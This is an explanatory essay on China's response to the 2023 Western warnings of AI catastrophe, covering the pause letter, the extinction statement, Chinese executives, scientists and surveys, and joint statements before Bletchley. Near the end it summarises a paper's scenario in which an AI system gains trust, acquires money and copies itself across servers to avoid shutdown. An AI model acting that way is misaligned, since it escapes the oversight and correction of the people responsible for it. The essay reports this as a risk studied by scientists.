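# How China received Western warnings of AI catastrophe in 2023

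## What were the 2023 warnings, and who in China was there to hear them?

In 2023 scientists, campaigners, company heads and finally governments warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. They meant mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the machines, and some meant human extinction. Most of the people giving these warnings lived in North America or Europe. China's response mattered more than that of any other country outside the West because China was the main rival of the United States in AI, and an American company or government would not readily slow down while a Chinese competitor carried on.

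Some Chinese scientists signed the warnings, while Chinese companies continued to develop AI. In October, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese set of principles. Two weeks later, on 1 November, the Chinese government joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Observers still disagree about whether Beijing believed the warnings, found it useful to agree with them, or wanted to help write the rules.

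### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Staff of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, then drafted an open letter with advice from AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and dated it 22 March. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter", called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the halt should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write common safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter also asked for lasting changes, including regulators dedicated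 to AI, tracking of very capable systems and of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that by 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed the open letter calling for a pause, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the international obligation to regulate AI, notes that no pause followed.

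On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a much shorter text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (the "extinction statement"). Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worst fears, and to show them how many others shared those fears. Bengio signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list of notable signatories in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also includes "AI professors from Chinese universities". In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spoke in general terms of guardrails, new institutions and global action.

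Only the pause letter proposed a remedy. People could sign the extinction statement without stopping anything they were doing, and the three company heads who signed it went on training new models. A government could also agree with it without stopping anything.

### What it takes for a warning to succeed

Scholars of international relations use "securitization" to mean presenting a problem as a threat to survival and so taking it out of ordinary politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998), which treats security as a type of politics that people can apply to a wide range of issues. On their account, an issue can be outside politics, a matter of normal policy with the usual debates and budgets, or securitized, in which case leaders claim powers that the usual rules would deny them. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the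 difference with road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism does. Societies accept the accidents as a given, while governments have fought wars and suspended civil rights over terrorism since September 2001.

The process starts with a speaker, the "securitizing actor", who declares that something with a claim to survive is in mortal danger and that only unusual measures can save it. The speaker need not hold office. Baele and Thomson recount in *Securitization Theory* that the 1998 book also allowed for lobbyists and pressure groups in this role. The pause letter fits the pattern well enough, since a campaigning group warned that human civilisation was in danger and called for a halt to training.

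Describing something as a threat is only a "securitizing move", however, and it can fail. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (Wertman and Kaunert, 2022) explains, from the 1998 text, that the move succeeds only if an audience agrees both that the threat exists and that the proposed measure is justified. An audience may accept that the threat exists but reject the measure, and much of China's response in 2023 makes sense only in light of that possibility.

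Thierry Balzacq distinguished moral support from formal support in a 2005 article that Wertman and Kaunert build on. A leader who wants a war seeks moral support from the public but needs formal support from the institution with the legal power to start it, which was parliament when Britain entered the Iraq war in 2003. A scientist's signature on an open letter about AI is moral support. A mandatory pause requires formal support, which in most countries has to come from a government.

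Some theorists would drop the audience altogether. Wertman and Kaunert report Rita Floyd's objection that the concept of an audience reflects how Wæver thinks security policy ought to work rather than observation of how it does. The objection is fair for leaders who act first and seek consent later, but it applies less to the 2023 warnings, because the people who issued them could not compel anyone themselves and had to rely on persuasion.

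A rival state is still an odd audience for these warnings. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007), places securitization "within a political community", which China and the United States do not form. The speakers were also mostly not addressing Beijing. The pause letter opens with a call to AI labs and names no country. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it meant "a very small pool of actors" able to train systems beyond GPT-4, and in March 2023 those actors were Western companies. Where the letter mentions political disruption from AI, the signatories express particular concern for democracy, an argument poorly suited to persuading the Chinese Communist Party.

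A rival also has reason to ask what the speaker stands to gain. In its FAQ, the Institute answered the objection that a pause would let other countries catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This could reassure an American who feared losing the lead, but a reader in Beijing could conclude that the pause would preserve that lead. International relations scholars call the general problem the security dilemma. When one state takes a precaution, others cannot tell whether its purpose is defensive, so they take precautions of their own.

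China nevertheless became an audience, largely because other audiences treated it as one. Wertman and Kaunert describe how a foreign government can become what they call a "political audience" without any legal say in the matter. They count a lack of objection as support. Before the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush could have attacked Iraq without Soviet support, but he thought that support was necessary for the war's legitimacy. In 1967 the Israeli government agreed with its army that Egyptian forces threatened the country's existence, but still would not authorise a first strike without American backing. The position of Western governments on AI in 2023 was close to Israel's in 1967, since ministers and legislators could fully accept the danger and still make their consent to any slowdown depend on what China did.

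There is some reason to think that this dependence decides the outcome. Nathan Sears, a political scientist who died in 2023, asked why states so regularly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humanity. He found that the central factor was consensus or rivalry among the great powers, according to the dissertation abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* applies this work to AI and focuses on whether leaders seek to protect humanity or the nation. Leaders who speak for humanity tend to call for collaboration and mutual restraint. Once they present the same danger as a matter of national security, the common effort tends to fail, and their actions often make the danger worse.

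### The Chinese audiences and their position in early 2023

Mark Salter, another theorist whom Wertman and Kaunert discuss, distinguishes elite, technocratic, scientific and popular settings, and argues that audiences are persuaded differently in each. His example is Total Information Awareness, an American surveillance programme. In 2003 the defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all backed it, but the Senate rejected it and it failed. The balance between these settings is different in China, where at least six groups need to be distinguished.

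The Party leadership, meaning Xi and the Politburo, could formally support a warning or block any other body from doing so. Below it, ministries and diplomats decided what support would mean in practice. The Cyberspace Administration, for instance, wrote the rules for AI services, while the Foreign Ministry handled dealings with the United Nations and the wording of international texts. State media chose which foreign warnings reached Chinese readers and what comment went with them. Companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent trained the models, so any halt would have applied to them. Scientists could make a warning more credible in China, and a few did so by signing. The public had the least influence and knew ChatGPT mostly secondhand, because OpenAI did not offer it in China.

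Stritzel doubts that a theory of persuasion built on a speaker and an audience suits non-democratic settings, because a shared understanding implies that people hold it voluntarily, and coercion or silence can look much the same from outside. This doubt is strongest for Chinese companies and the public, whose agreement with official policy is weak evidence of what they think. It is weaker for the leadership, which was free to reject the warnings. Wertman and Kaunert answer that every regime has its own bodies that confer legitimacy, and that the analyst has to find them. When King Fahd of Saudi Arabia wanted American troops in the country in 1990, for example, he needed a fatwa from the religious establishment. In China, the Party is the body whose consent matters for AI policy.

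These groups were also hearing a different message about AI and security from their own government. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng 2021) argued that Beijing was presenting AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Old anxieties about technological weakness and the regime's concern for its own safety made it easy to present AI this way. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng 2025), ChatGPT's success then heightened both worries, making Chinese officials and experts anxious about losing ground to the United States and about threats to ideological and regime security. So when Western scientists called AI a danger, Chinese listeners already had two other dangers in mind. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so a sentence about keeping AI systems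 under human control can be read as one about protecting the state.

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Chinese companies estimated that they were about two years behind GPT-4. On that estimate, a six-month halt to training above the level of GPT-4 would not have stopped any Chinese project, and it would have cut the gap from twenty-four months to eighteen if Chinese labs had kept their pace. On paper, the pause slightly favoured China. The letter's lasting measures could have worked against it, because governments would track large pools of computing power in any country that caught up, and the United States was already putting pressure on China's computing power.

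That pressure took the form of export controls. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard hardware for training large models. It also restricted sales of tools for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. On 17 October 2023 the department removed the link-speed threshold, which meant these versions also needed a licence, and tightened the rules on chip-making tools.

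American officials justified the controls on national security grounds, and their chief concern was Chinese military use of AI. Beijing therefore heard the US government describe a danger from China within months of hearing American scientists and company heads describe a danger to everyone, which called for cooperation. In Sears's terms, securitization on behalf of the nation was well under way before the appeal on behalf of humanity began.

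### Three ways to read China's acceptance

In November 2023, the Chinese government agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. It may have been sincere, acting tactically, or seeking standing. These motives can mix, but each would probably lead to different conduct.

If Chinese leaders had come to fear a catastrophe, they would make sacrifices at home to prevent one, even though no foreign audience would reward them. They might require tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, fund research on how to keep AI systems under control, or order a leading Chinese developer to wait. Such steps would be informative because they require sacrifices. China had plenty of rules that the Party would have wanted anyway, but these are poor evidence of such a fear. Zeng describes the Chinese measures on generative AI that followed ChatGPT as a way to preserve domestic stability,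 a purpose they would serve whether or not anyone in Beijing had worried about extinction.

A government acting tactically would prefer promises without deadlines, inspection or legal force, and it would ask for something in return, most obviously relief from the export controls. Its officials would talk about catastrophe mainly to foreigners.

Standing depends on taking part in negotiations and drafting the text. A state that wanted it would found its own forums, or steer the subject towards bodies where many members are friendly to it, such as the United Nations. Its diplomats would talk more about the equal right of all countries to make the rules than about what an uncontrolled AI system might do.

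Leaders who truly feared a catastrophe might still set up a separate forum, because they distrusted one run by Western governments, and might still ask for chips, so neither act shows that they were insincere. Spending and restraint inside China are the best test of sincerity. It is harder to tell whether China was bargaining or seeking standing. That should become clearer once Washington has refused the request for chips, because a government that was bargaining would lose interest, while one that wanted to lead would continue at its own expense. Agreement in 2023 required very little of China, so what its government did over the next three years is better evidence.

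### Timeline, March to November 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4. |
| 16 March | Baidu presents Ernie Bot. |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter; the press reports it widely from 29 March. |
| 28 April | China's Politburo calls for attention to general-purpose AI and to its risks. |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement. |
| 18 July | The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI, with China taking part. |
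| 15 August | China's interim rules for generative AI services take effect. |
| 17 October | The United States widens its export controls on chips and chip-making tools. |
| 18 October | Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative. |
| 1 November | China, 27 other countries and the European Union agree the Bletchley Declaration. |

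## Did people in China think the call for a pause was meant to hold China back?

Some people in China probably thought the pause was meant to hold the country back, but very few said so publicly in 2023. The clearest statement of this suspicion is a pseudonymous post on an American web forum. Chinese executives rejected the pause the day after the letter made headlines, arguing that China needed the technology and that nobody could stop it, but they did not allege a hidden motive. Several Chinese scientists signed the letter, a state newspaper endorsed the pause, and in a quick online survey slightly more respondents supported some kind of pause than opposed one.

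### The companies' replies

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, gave the bluntest reply on 30 March, in a post on the social media platform Weibo. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry* (Liu, 2023) reported his view that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early to worry about the risks. Zhou added that failing to develop such models was the real danger, or the "greatest insecurity" in China Daily's translation. The Chinese word behind "insecurity" was almost certainly a negative of *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", and his reply depends on that double meaning. The letter called for protection from what the machines might do, whereas Zhou was thinking of what would happen to a country without them.

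Zhou did not dismiss the letter altogether. In Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), he granted that something beyond human imagination had happened as GPT evolved, but he thought AI's evolution no longer depended on what any individual wanted. He expected people who worked with AI to become "Homo sapiens 2.0". He said the potential risks of GPT-5 would not affect the development of China's models.

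Other executives spoke that day at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the technology company iFlytek, did not want AI development to stop or slow down and doubted that it could: "once tech advances, there is no way to stop or reverse it". Du also called AI a double-edged sword and asked for more work on safe and controllable AI. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of Baidu, urged Chinese companies to act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much. Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University, told the forum that people should embrace technological change rather than worry about it.

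These companies had obvious commercial reasons to object, so a refusal to stop is weak evidence that a Chinese executive suspected a foreign plot. Baidu had presented Ernie Bot two weeks earlier, iFlytek was developing a similar model, and 360 had already shown some of its work. American developers were little more willing to pause. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, no one from OpenAI signed, although some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft did.

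Zhou did argue partly from national rivalry. He said that GPT would raise productivity and so make a country more competitive, and that China therefore had to catch up. But he did not claim that a rival had exaggerated the danger in order to stay ahead, and wanting to catch up does not imply that he believed this.

Chinese researchers who opposed the pause mostly argued about the technology or about whether a halt was feasible. Jin Xianmin, who works on quantum communication at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, objected in *Global Times* that human civilisation should be able to move forward. In the *National Business Daily* in early April, several academics doubted that there was much to fear yet. They argued that GPT-4 only did what people told it and was nowhere near self-awareness, which they saw as the important threshold. One compared human intelligence to the speed of light, as a limit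 that no computer could pass.

Feasibility is also the first concern in *【中国论坛热词解码】(第87期)专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023), a guide to the debate's English vocabulary from CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University. Its introduction warns that legislation was probably lacking, that the wider technology community would be very hard to persuade, and that governments were unlikely to act quickly. Zhang's *Elon Musk Says Pause in AI Development to Be Safer?* (2023) answers the question in its title with "That's Not True".

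### Chinese supporters of the pause

The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported interviews with signatories of the letter in mainland China and Hong Kong. Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's AI research institute, told the newspaper that some people had expected AI to take decades or even centuries to outgrow human imagination, but "we only have a couple of years". Cai warned against simply praying that a stronger AI would still have compassion for people, and suggested using the remaining time to coach it to be good.

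The other signatories had more everyday worries. Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, did not agree with everything in the letter but hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models. He also expected many people to lose their jobs. Zhao Yaxiong, who ran a software start-up, thought it was a dangerous sign that people had begun using ChatGPT to grade research papers. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, said the university would ask students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy on coursework and exams. Only Cai talked about anything close to a catastrophe, and none of these people told the newspaper that a pause would help or hurt China against the United States.

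The interviews are better evidence of Chinese support than the list of signatures, which was unreliable in its first days. Vice reported that impostors had signed as Xi Jinping, OpenAI's head Sam Altman, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Future of Life Institute said that the letter had circulated on social media before its planned release and that some people had maliciously added others' names. The institute removed the false names, stopped displaying new signatures until it had verified them, and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

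On 3 April the state newspaper China Daily supported the letter in an unsigned opinion piece, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), which argued that it was time to press a "suspension button" for giant AI systems. The piece called this "the only way for humanity to prevent high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable", a stronger claim than the letter made. It also cited with approval the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute had organised.

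The China Daily opinion piece suggests that, five days after the letter made headlines, the propaganda authorities had not told state media to treat it as an American trick. But one opinion piece doesn't prove that the leadership wanted a pause. China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners, so its editors may have been thinking of how China would look abroad.

Other Chinese outlets were sympathetic or passed on criticism from the West. Secrss, a Chinese-language site for cybersecurity professionals, noted that Altman himself was somewhat frightened of what AI might do to jobs, elections and the spread of false information. It concluded that if even the makers could not fully understand or control their systems, AI research might indeed have become an out-of-control race. *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research*, published by the state broadcaster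 CGTN, relayed a Reuters report on Western researchers who accused the letter's organisers of putting imagined apocalypses above present harms such as racist or sexist bias. The ulterior motive it mentioned was Elon Musk's supposed wish to slow down business competitors, not China. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called that idea "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter.

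### The survey of 566 people

Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the letter. (He is not the Zeng whose work on AI and regime security was discussed earlier.) Within days, two research centres that he runs put an anonymous questionnaire online, and by 4 April 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered it. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* gives the results as percentages, which this table converts into numbers of people.

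| Answer to the call for a pause | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training above the level of GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| No answer given in the published results | 6.88% | 39 |

The first two rows add up to 33.04% in favour of some kind of pause, slightly more than the share against. It is hard to say that either side won, because the doubters in the fourth row, who think a pause would fail, may or may not wish it could work.

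People who worked on large models were more opposed to the pause than other respondents. The centres described 45.71% in two incompatible ways, as the share of opponents who worked on large models and as the share of large-model workers who were opponents. Only the second fits the arithmetic, because no whole number out of 173 opponents gives 45.71%. The figure does match 32 out of 70, and 57 out of 70 gives the 81.43% of large-model workers who supported mandatory rules. More than 24% of the people who worked on large models or elsewhere in AI nevertheless supported a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Support was higher among people in psychology, medicine and biology, and the humanities and social sciences.

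Respondents agreed far more about regulation, with 90.81% saying that every large model used in services to society should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework. Among those who opposed the pause, 82.66% said so. Most respondents were also optimistic about the technology, with 86.04% expecting large models to have a positive effect on society and 84.1% expecting one on themselves.

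The centres invited people to give their reasons, which are the most direct evidence of whether anyone suspected a plot. Opponents and doubters wrote that large models did more good than harm, that development and governance should proceed together, or that a real halt was impossible. Others thought the models were overrated and the concerns meaningless. One remark, that "calling for a pause is just a show", questions the sincerity of the people behind the letter but does not suggest that they were acting against China.

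The only explicit mention of competition between nations came from supporters of a pause. According to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 0.15% of participants said a pause was needed partly because large models were dangerous as a tool of such competition. Since 0.15% of 566 people is less than one person, the figure probably represents a single comment that the centres counted on some other basis.

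The centres did not say how they found their respondents, 92.05% of whom already knew about large models at a time when most people in China could not have used ChatGPT. Followers of a scientist who had signed the letter may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate support for a pause. The question about mandatory rules was also easy to agree with, since it mentioned no drawbacks and few people will say they oppose ethics and safety. None of the reported questions was about whether the letter served American interests. The survey is useful mainly as a record of how several hundred well-informed Chinese people explained their views in the first week, when they rarely mentioned rivalry with the United States.

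In a better-documented survey in April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities through online platforms open only to students there. Of these students, 35.16% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI, 43.29% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure. In an American YouGov poll in 2023, 58% to 61% supported a pause, depending on the wording.

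Suspicion of American motives could explain some of that difference, but the students' optimism is a simpler explanation. Four in five expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17.32% thought it might eventually threaten the human race. People who see little danger have little reason to want a pause, whoever proposes it. Corvino and Li also found that 60.7% did not believe AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. That answer is hard to reconcile with the view that American safety talk is a trick. But it also matches official policy, and some students may have given it for that reason, since they had to provide their WeChat IDs to get paid.

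### How a pause could have worked against China

A Chinese official who suspected a trick would have had good reason. Less than six months after Washington restricted chip sales to China, a mostly American group proposed that nobody train a model better than one an American company had just released. The Future of Life Institute did not ask anyone to withdraw existing systems, so American firms would have kept the best product on the market during the pause. Most of the outside experts with the experience to audit the labs also worked in the West, so by taking part, China would have opened its labs to people from the country that was trying to keep chips from it.

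Lao Mein (2023), in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, made the political side of this argument on 25 April. Lao Mein is the pen name of someone writing from China on LessWrong, a forum where many regulars worry about AI. The post replied to Western readers who had taken a new Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty. Lao Mein asked them to imagine a scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that a few fringe American scientists want to limit AI by treaty, while the Americans are "doing their hardest to cripple our own AI development". The scientist then vouches for the Americans' good faith and adds that they have even promised not to widen their lead. Lao Mein expected no Chinese scientist to try this, because China "wants to win" and punishes odd ideas more harshly than America does.

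The signatories could be sincere about the danger under this version of the argument. If the proposal suited Washington, a Chinese official would still have reason to refuse it, whatever the official thought of signatories such as Yoshua Bengio.

Whether a pause would have suited Washington depends on what it covered. A freeze on all large models would have kept China about two years behind, by Zhou's estimate. The letter did not propose this, and only 5.65% of respondents in the survey chose it. The letter's proposal, a halt on models above the level of GPT-4, would have let Chinese companies narrow the gap. The Future of Life Institute suggested that the limit might be set as an amount of computation per training run, which would have restricted companies that were short of chips the least.

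But under the letter's terms, American labs could still have bought chips, gathered data, improved their methods and studied their existing models, then started larger training runs when the six months were over. Chinese labs could have done the same, though export controls made it harder for them to buy chips. If the American labs had made up half of the lost time this way, China would have narrowed a gap of about twenty-four months by three. The pause would then have helped China slightly, not locked in the American lead.

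The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and a much longer one could have held China back. After two years, Chinese companies might have caught up with GPT-4, and the limit would then have applied to them too. When it was lifted, the side with more computing power would have pulled ahead, and the export controls were meant to ensure that this was the American side. The suspicion therefore makes much more sense as a worry about an open-ended international regime than as an account of the six months that the letter proposed.

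### The same suspicion in America and India

Some people outside China thought the pause would help China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, opposed a six-month pause because "it will simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss suitable guardrails instead. His opposition is evidence against the idea that the pause was meant to hold China back. Schmidt was one of the Americans who cared most about keeping America ahead, and one would expect them to support a pause designed to do that.

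In *Halting AI*, published in the Indian outlet Firstpost, Das (2023) repeated the Hong Kong newspaper's interviews with Chinese signatories and then questioned their motives. Das argued that Musk wanted time to build a competitor to ChatGPT, and that China was in a similar position because it lacked the latest processors and would struggle to outdo GPT-4. Das also noted that Baidu had backed out of a public showcase of Ernie Bot.

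Das was right that a halt above GPT-4 favoured those who were behind. But only a handful of academics and entrepreneurs in China had called for one, and their stated reasons had nothing to do with catching up. The companies that stood to gain from the delay spoke against it. If Zhou or Du had seen the letter as a chance to close the gap, they could have praised it and carried on training. They seem to have been responding to the general idea of stopping AI, as Schmidt was, without considering whom the GPT-4 limit would affect.

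A second article in the same American magazine offered a different answer to Schmidt. On 11 April, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require companies to submit generative AI for an official security assessment before offering it to the public. Fortune (2023) remarked that China was limiting itself days after people had warned that a pause would only help it, and expected the rules to hold back firms such as Alibaba and SenseTime. This answers Schmidt only in part, because the assessment was required only before public release, and a Chinese company could still train as large a model as its chips allowed. Fortune also saw the rules as an extension of the Party's existing controls on the internet, so they are poor evidence that Beijing shared the letter's fears.

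### Who made the accusation in 2023

None of the Chinese executives, signatories and news outlets quoted above said the letter was meant to hold China back. Lao Mein's post is almost the only direct evidence that anyone in China held this view in 2023. In it, Lao Mein only predicts how Chinese officials would receive a proposal for a treaty, and gives no sign of having spoken to any.

Readers of the post challenged it at the time. One complained that it offered almost no evidence, for instance from Chinese newspapers. Another, who had lived in China until 2015, said their interview about AI safety with the Chinese magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A Westerner who had done business in China thought that people there had commonly dismissed Western ideals as hypocrisy about ten years earlier, but had more recently come to see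 many young Westerners as sincere but deluded about what could work. On that account, a Chinese reader of the pause letter might have thought its authors foolish without doubting their sincerity.

Lao Mein's own experience also suggests that suspicion was not widespread. A comment in the same discussion, apparently by Lao Mein, describes raising the risks of AI with colleagues. They did not deny the problem or play it down. Most found it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company paid well for work on it, and went back to what they were doing.

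By the end of 2023, a broader form of the accusation was circulating. Corvino and Li, citing a Nikkei article from that December, mention observers who saw Western "AI doomerism" as a preoccupation of rich countries and perhaps an attempt to hinder technological progress in the Global South. They do not say these observers were Chinese, but they suggest that China could benefit from such feelings when it presents itself as an ally of developing countries.

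More people in China may have shared the suspicion but kept it out of print. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined more than 60 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Competition between the United States and China was a central theme of all four essays, yet only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned it. One financial news provider translated almost all of an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks the writers and editors were probably censoring themselves, and that their readers cared more about the technology than about geopolitics.

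This kind of self-censorship would not necessarily have hidden an accusation against America. The passages that Chinese editors cut or softened described China or its ruling party as an adversary, which is risky to print in China. Accusing Americans of trying to hold China back carries much less risk, and the nationalist Global Times does it regularly. But the newspaper's 30 March 2023 report on the pause letter included Zhou's and Jin's objections and did not make that accusation. Open suspicion is easier to find in later years. For example, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) warned that corporate calls for a pause could become "instruments of geopolitical competition".

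## Which Chinese scientists signed the warnings, and did they speak for the state?

At least eight researchers based in mainland China signed one or more of the joint warnings that followed the pause letter in 2023. Half of them worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and several advised the government, though none signed as an official. The authorities almost certainly tolerated what they did and may have approved some of it beforehand. But there is no evidence the scientists were acting on instructions, and they asked for some things the government did not support.

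### The extinction statement

More than 370 people had signed the extinction statement by its release on 30 May. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among them. The most prominent was Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who ran Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The others were Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, whose research centres had run the online survey about the pause letter.

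The Center for AI Safety's current list includes two more people with posts in China. Zhang Jianyi is a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, a college that belongs to the General Office of the Party's Central Committee and trains cryptography specialists. Alvin Wang Graylin was China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company.

Three signatures out of 370 is less than 1%. An American non-profit collected the names, so the low share partly reflects whom it knew and could reach, and is weak evidence of how many Chinese scientists would have agreed if asked.

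### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain held the presidency that month and had made the meeting one of its main events, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by the independent organisation Security Council Report. The three briefers were UN secretary-general António Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, whom the preview listed by his academic post.

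Zeng Yi told the Council that AI could replace humankind and drive it extinct, in either the short or the long term. He published the text as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). His reasons differed from those of most Western signatories. He did not think current systems were truly intelligent, since they process information without understanding it, and he found it "very funny, misleading and irresponsible" that chatbots say "I think". He thought the short-term danger was that people had not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. The long-term danger was that nobody had given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought finding such reasons might take decades, and that people might first have to change how they treated each other and other species.

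He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI, peace and security, and said that humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. He also wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, as Chinese diplomats usually do.

Zeng Yi was not speaking for China at this meeting. China's ambassador gave a separate speech, which the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* summarizes without any mention of extinction. But the next day the state-run Global Times published Zeng Yi's briefing, so the authorities evidently did not mind a scientist from a state academy warning the world about human extinction.

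### Two texts before the Bletchley summit

In October, Chinese scientists helped to organise a warning for the first time. Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in convening what became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yao is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October, so it began on the day Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative.

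Before the group published its statement, some of its members and other colleagues released a longer paper. CHAI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), an announcement from Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, dates the paper to 24 October. The paper had 24 authors. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that four were Chinese: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law.

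*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) was mainly concerned with systems that plan and pursue goals on their own. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend, so even a careful developer could give it a bad goal by accident, and a criminal could do so deliberately. A capable system with a bad goal might then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers so that no one could shut it down. The paper also described a slower route, in which companies and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because those that insist on human checks fall behind. Either way, people could irreversibly lose control, which the paper warned could end in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

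They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted regulators to keep a register of frontier systems under development and test them for dangerous abilities before release. They also urged governments to be ready to license the development of future systems that might escape human control, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

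The four Chinese authors therefore agreed to much more than the extinction statement contained. In March, Chinese executives had said that nobody could or should stop AI. Seven months later one of the four, a former president of Baidu, agreed that governments needed the power to stop it, though only for exceptionally capable systems.

The Ditchley Park statement followed on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text and lists its 19 signatories. Four were based in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems "may escape human control altogether". They believed that these dangers together might pose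 an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades.

Their proposals were quite specific:

- **Registration.** Developers, sellers and users would have to register any model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions.
- **Audits.** Independent outsiders would check the security and safety of frontier models, while governments monitored large data centres and kept track of accidents.
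- **Red lines.** If a system crossed a defined limit, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that this would not happen.
- **Money.** Leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments would fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

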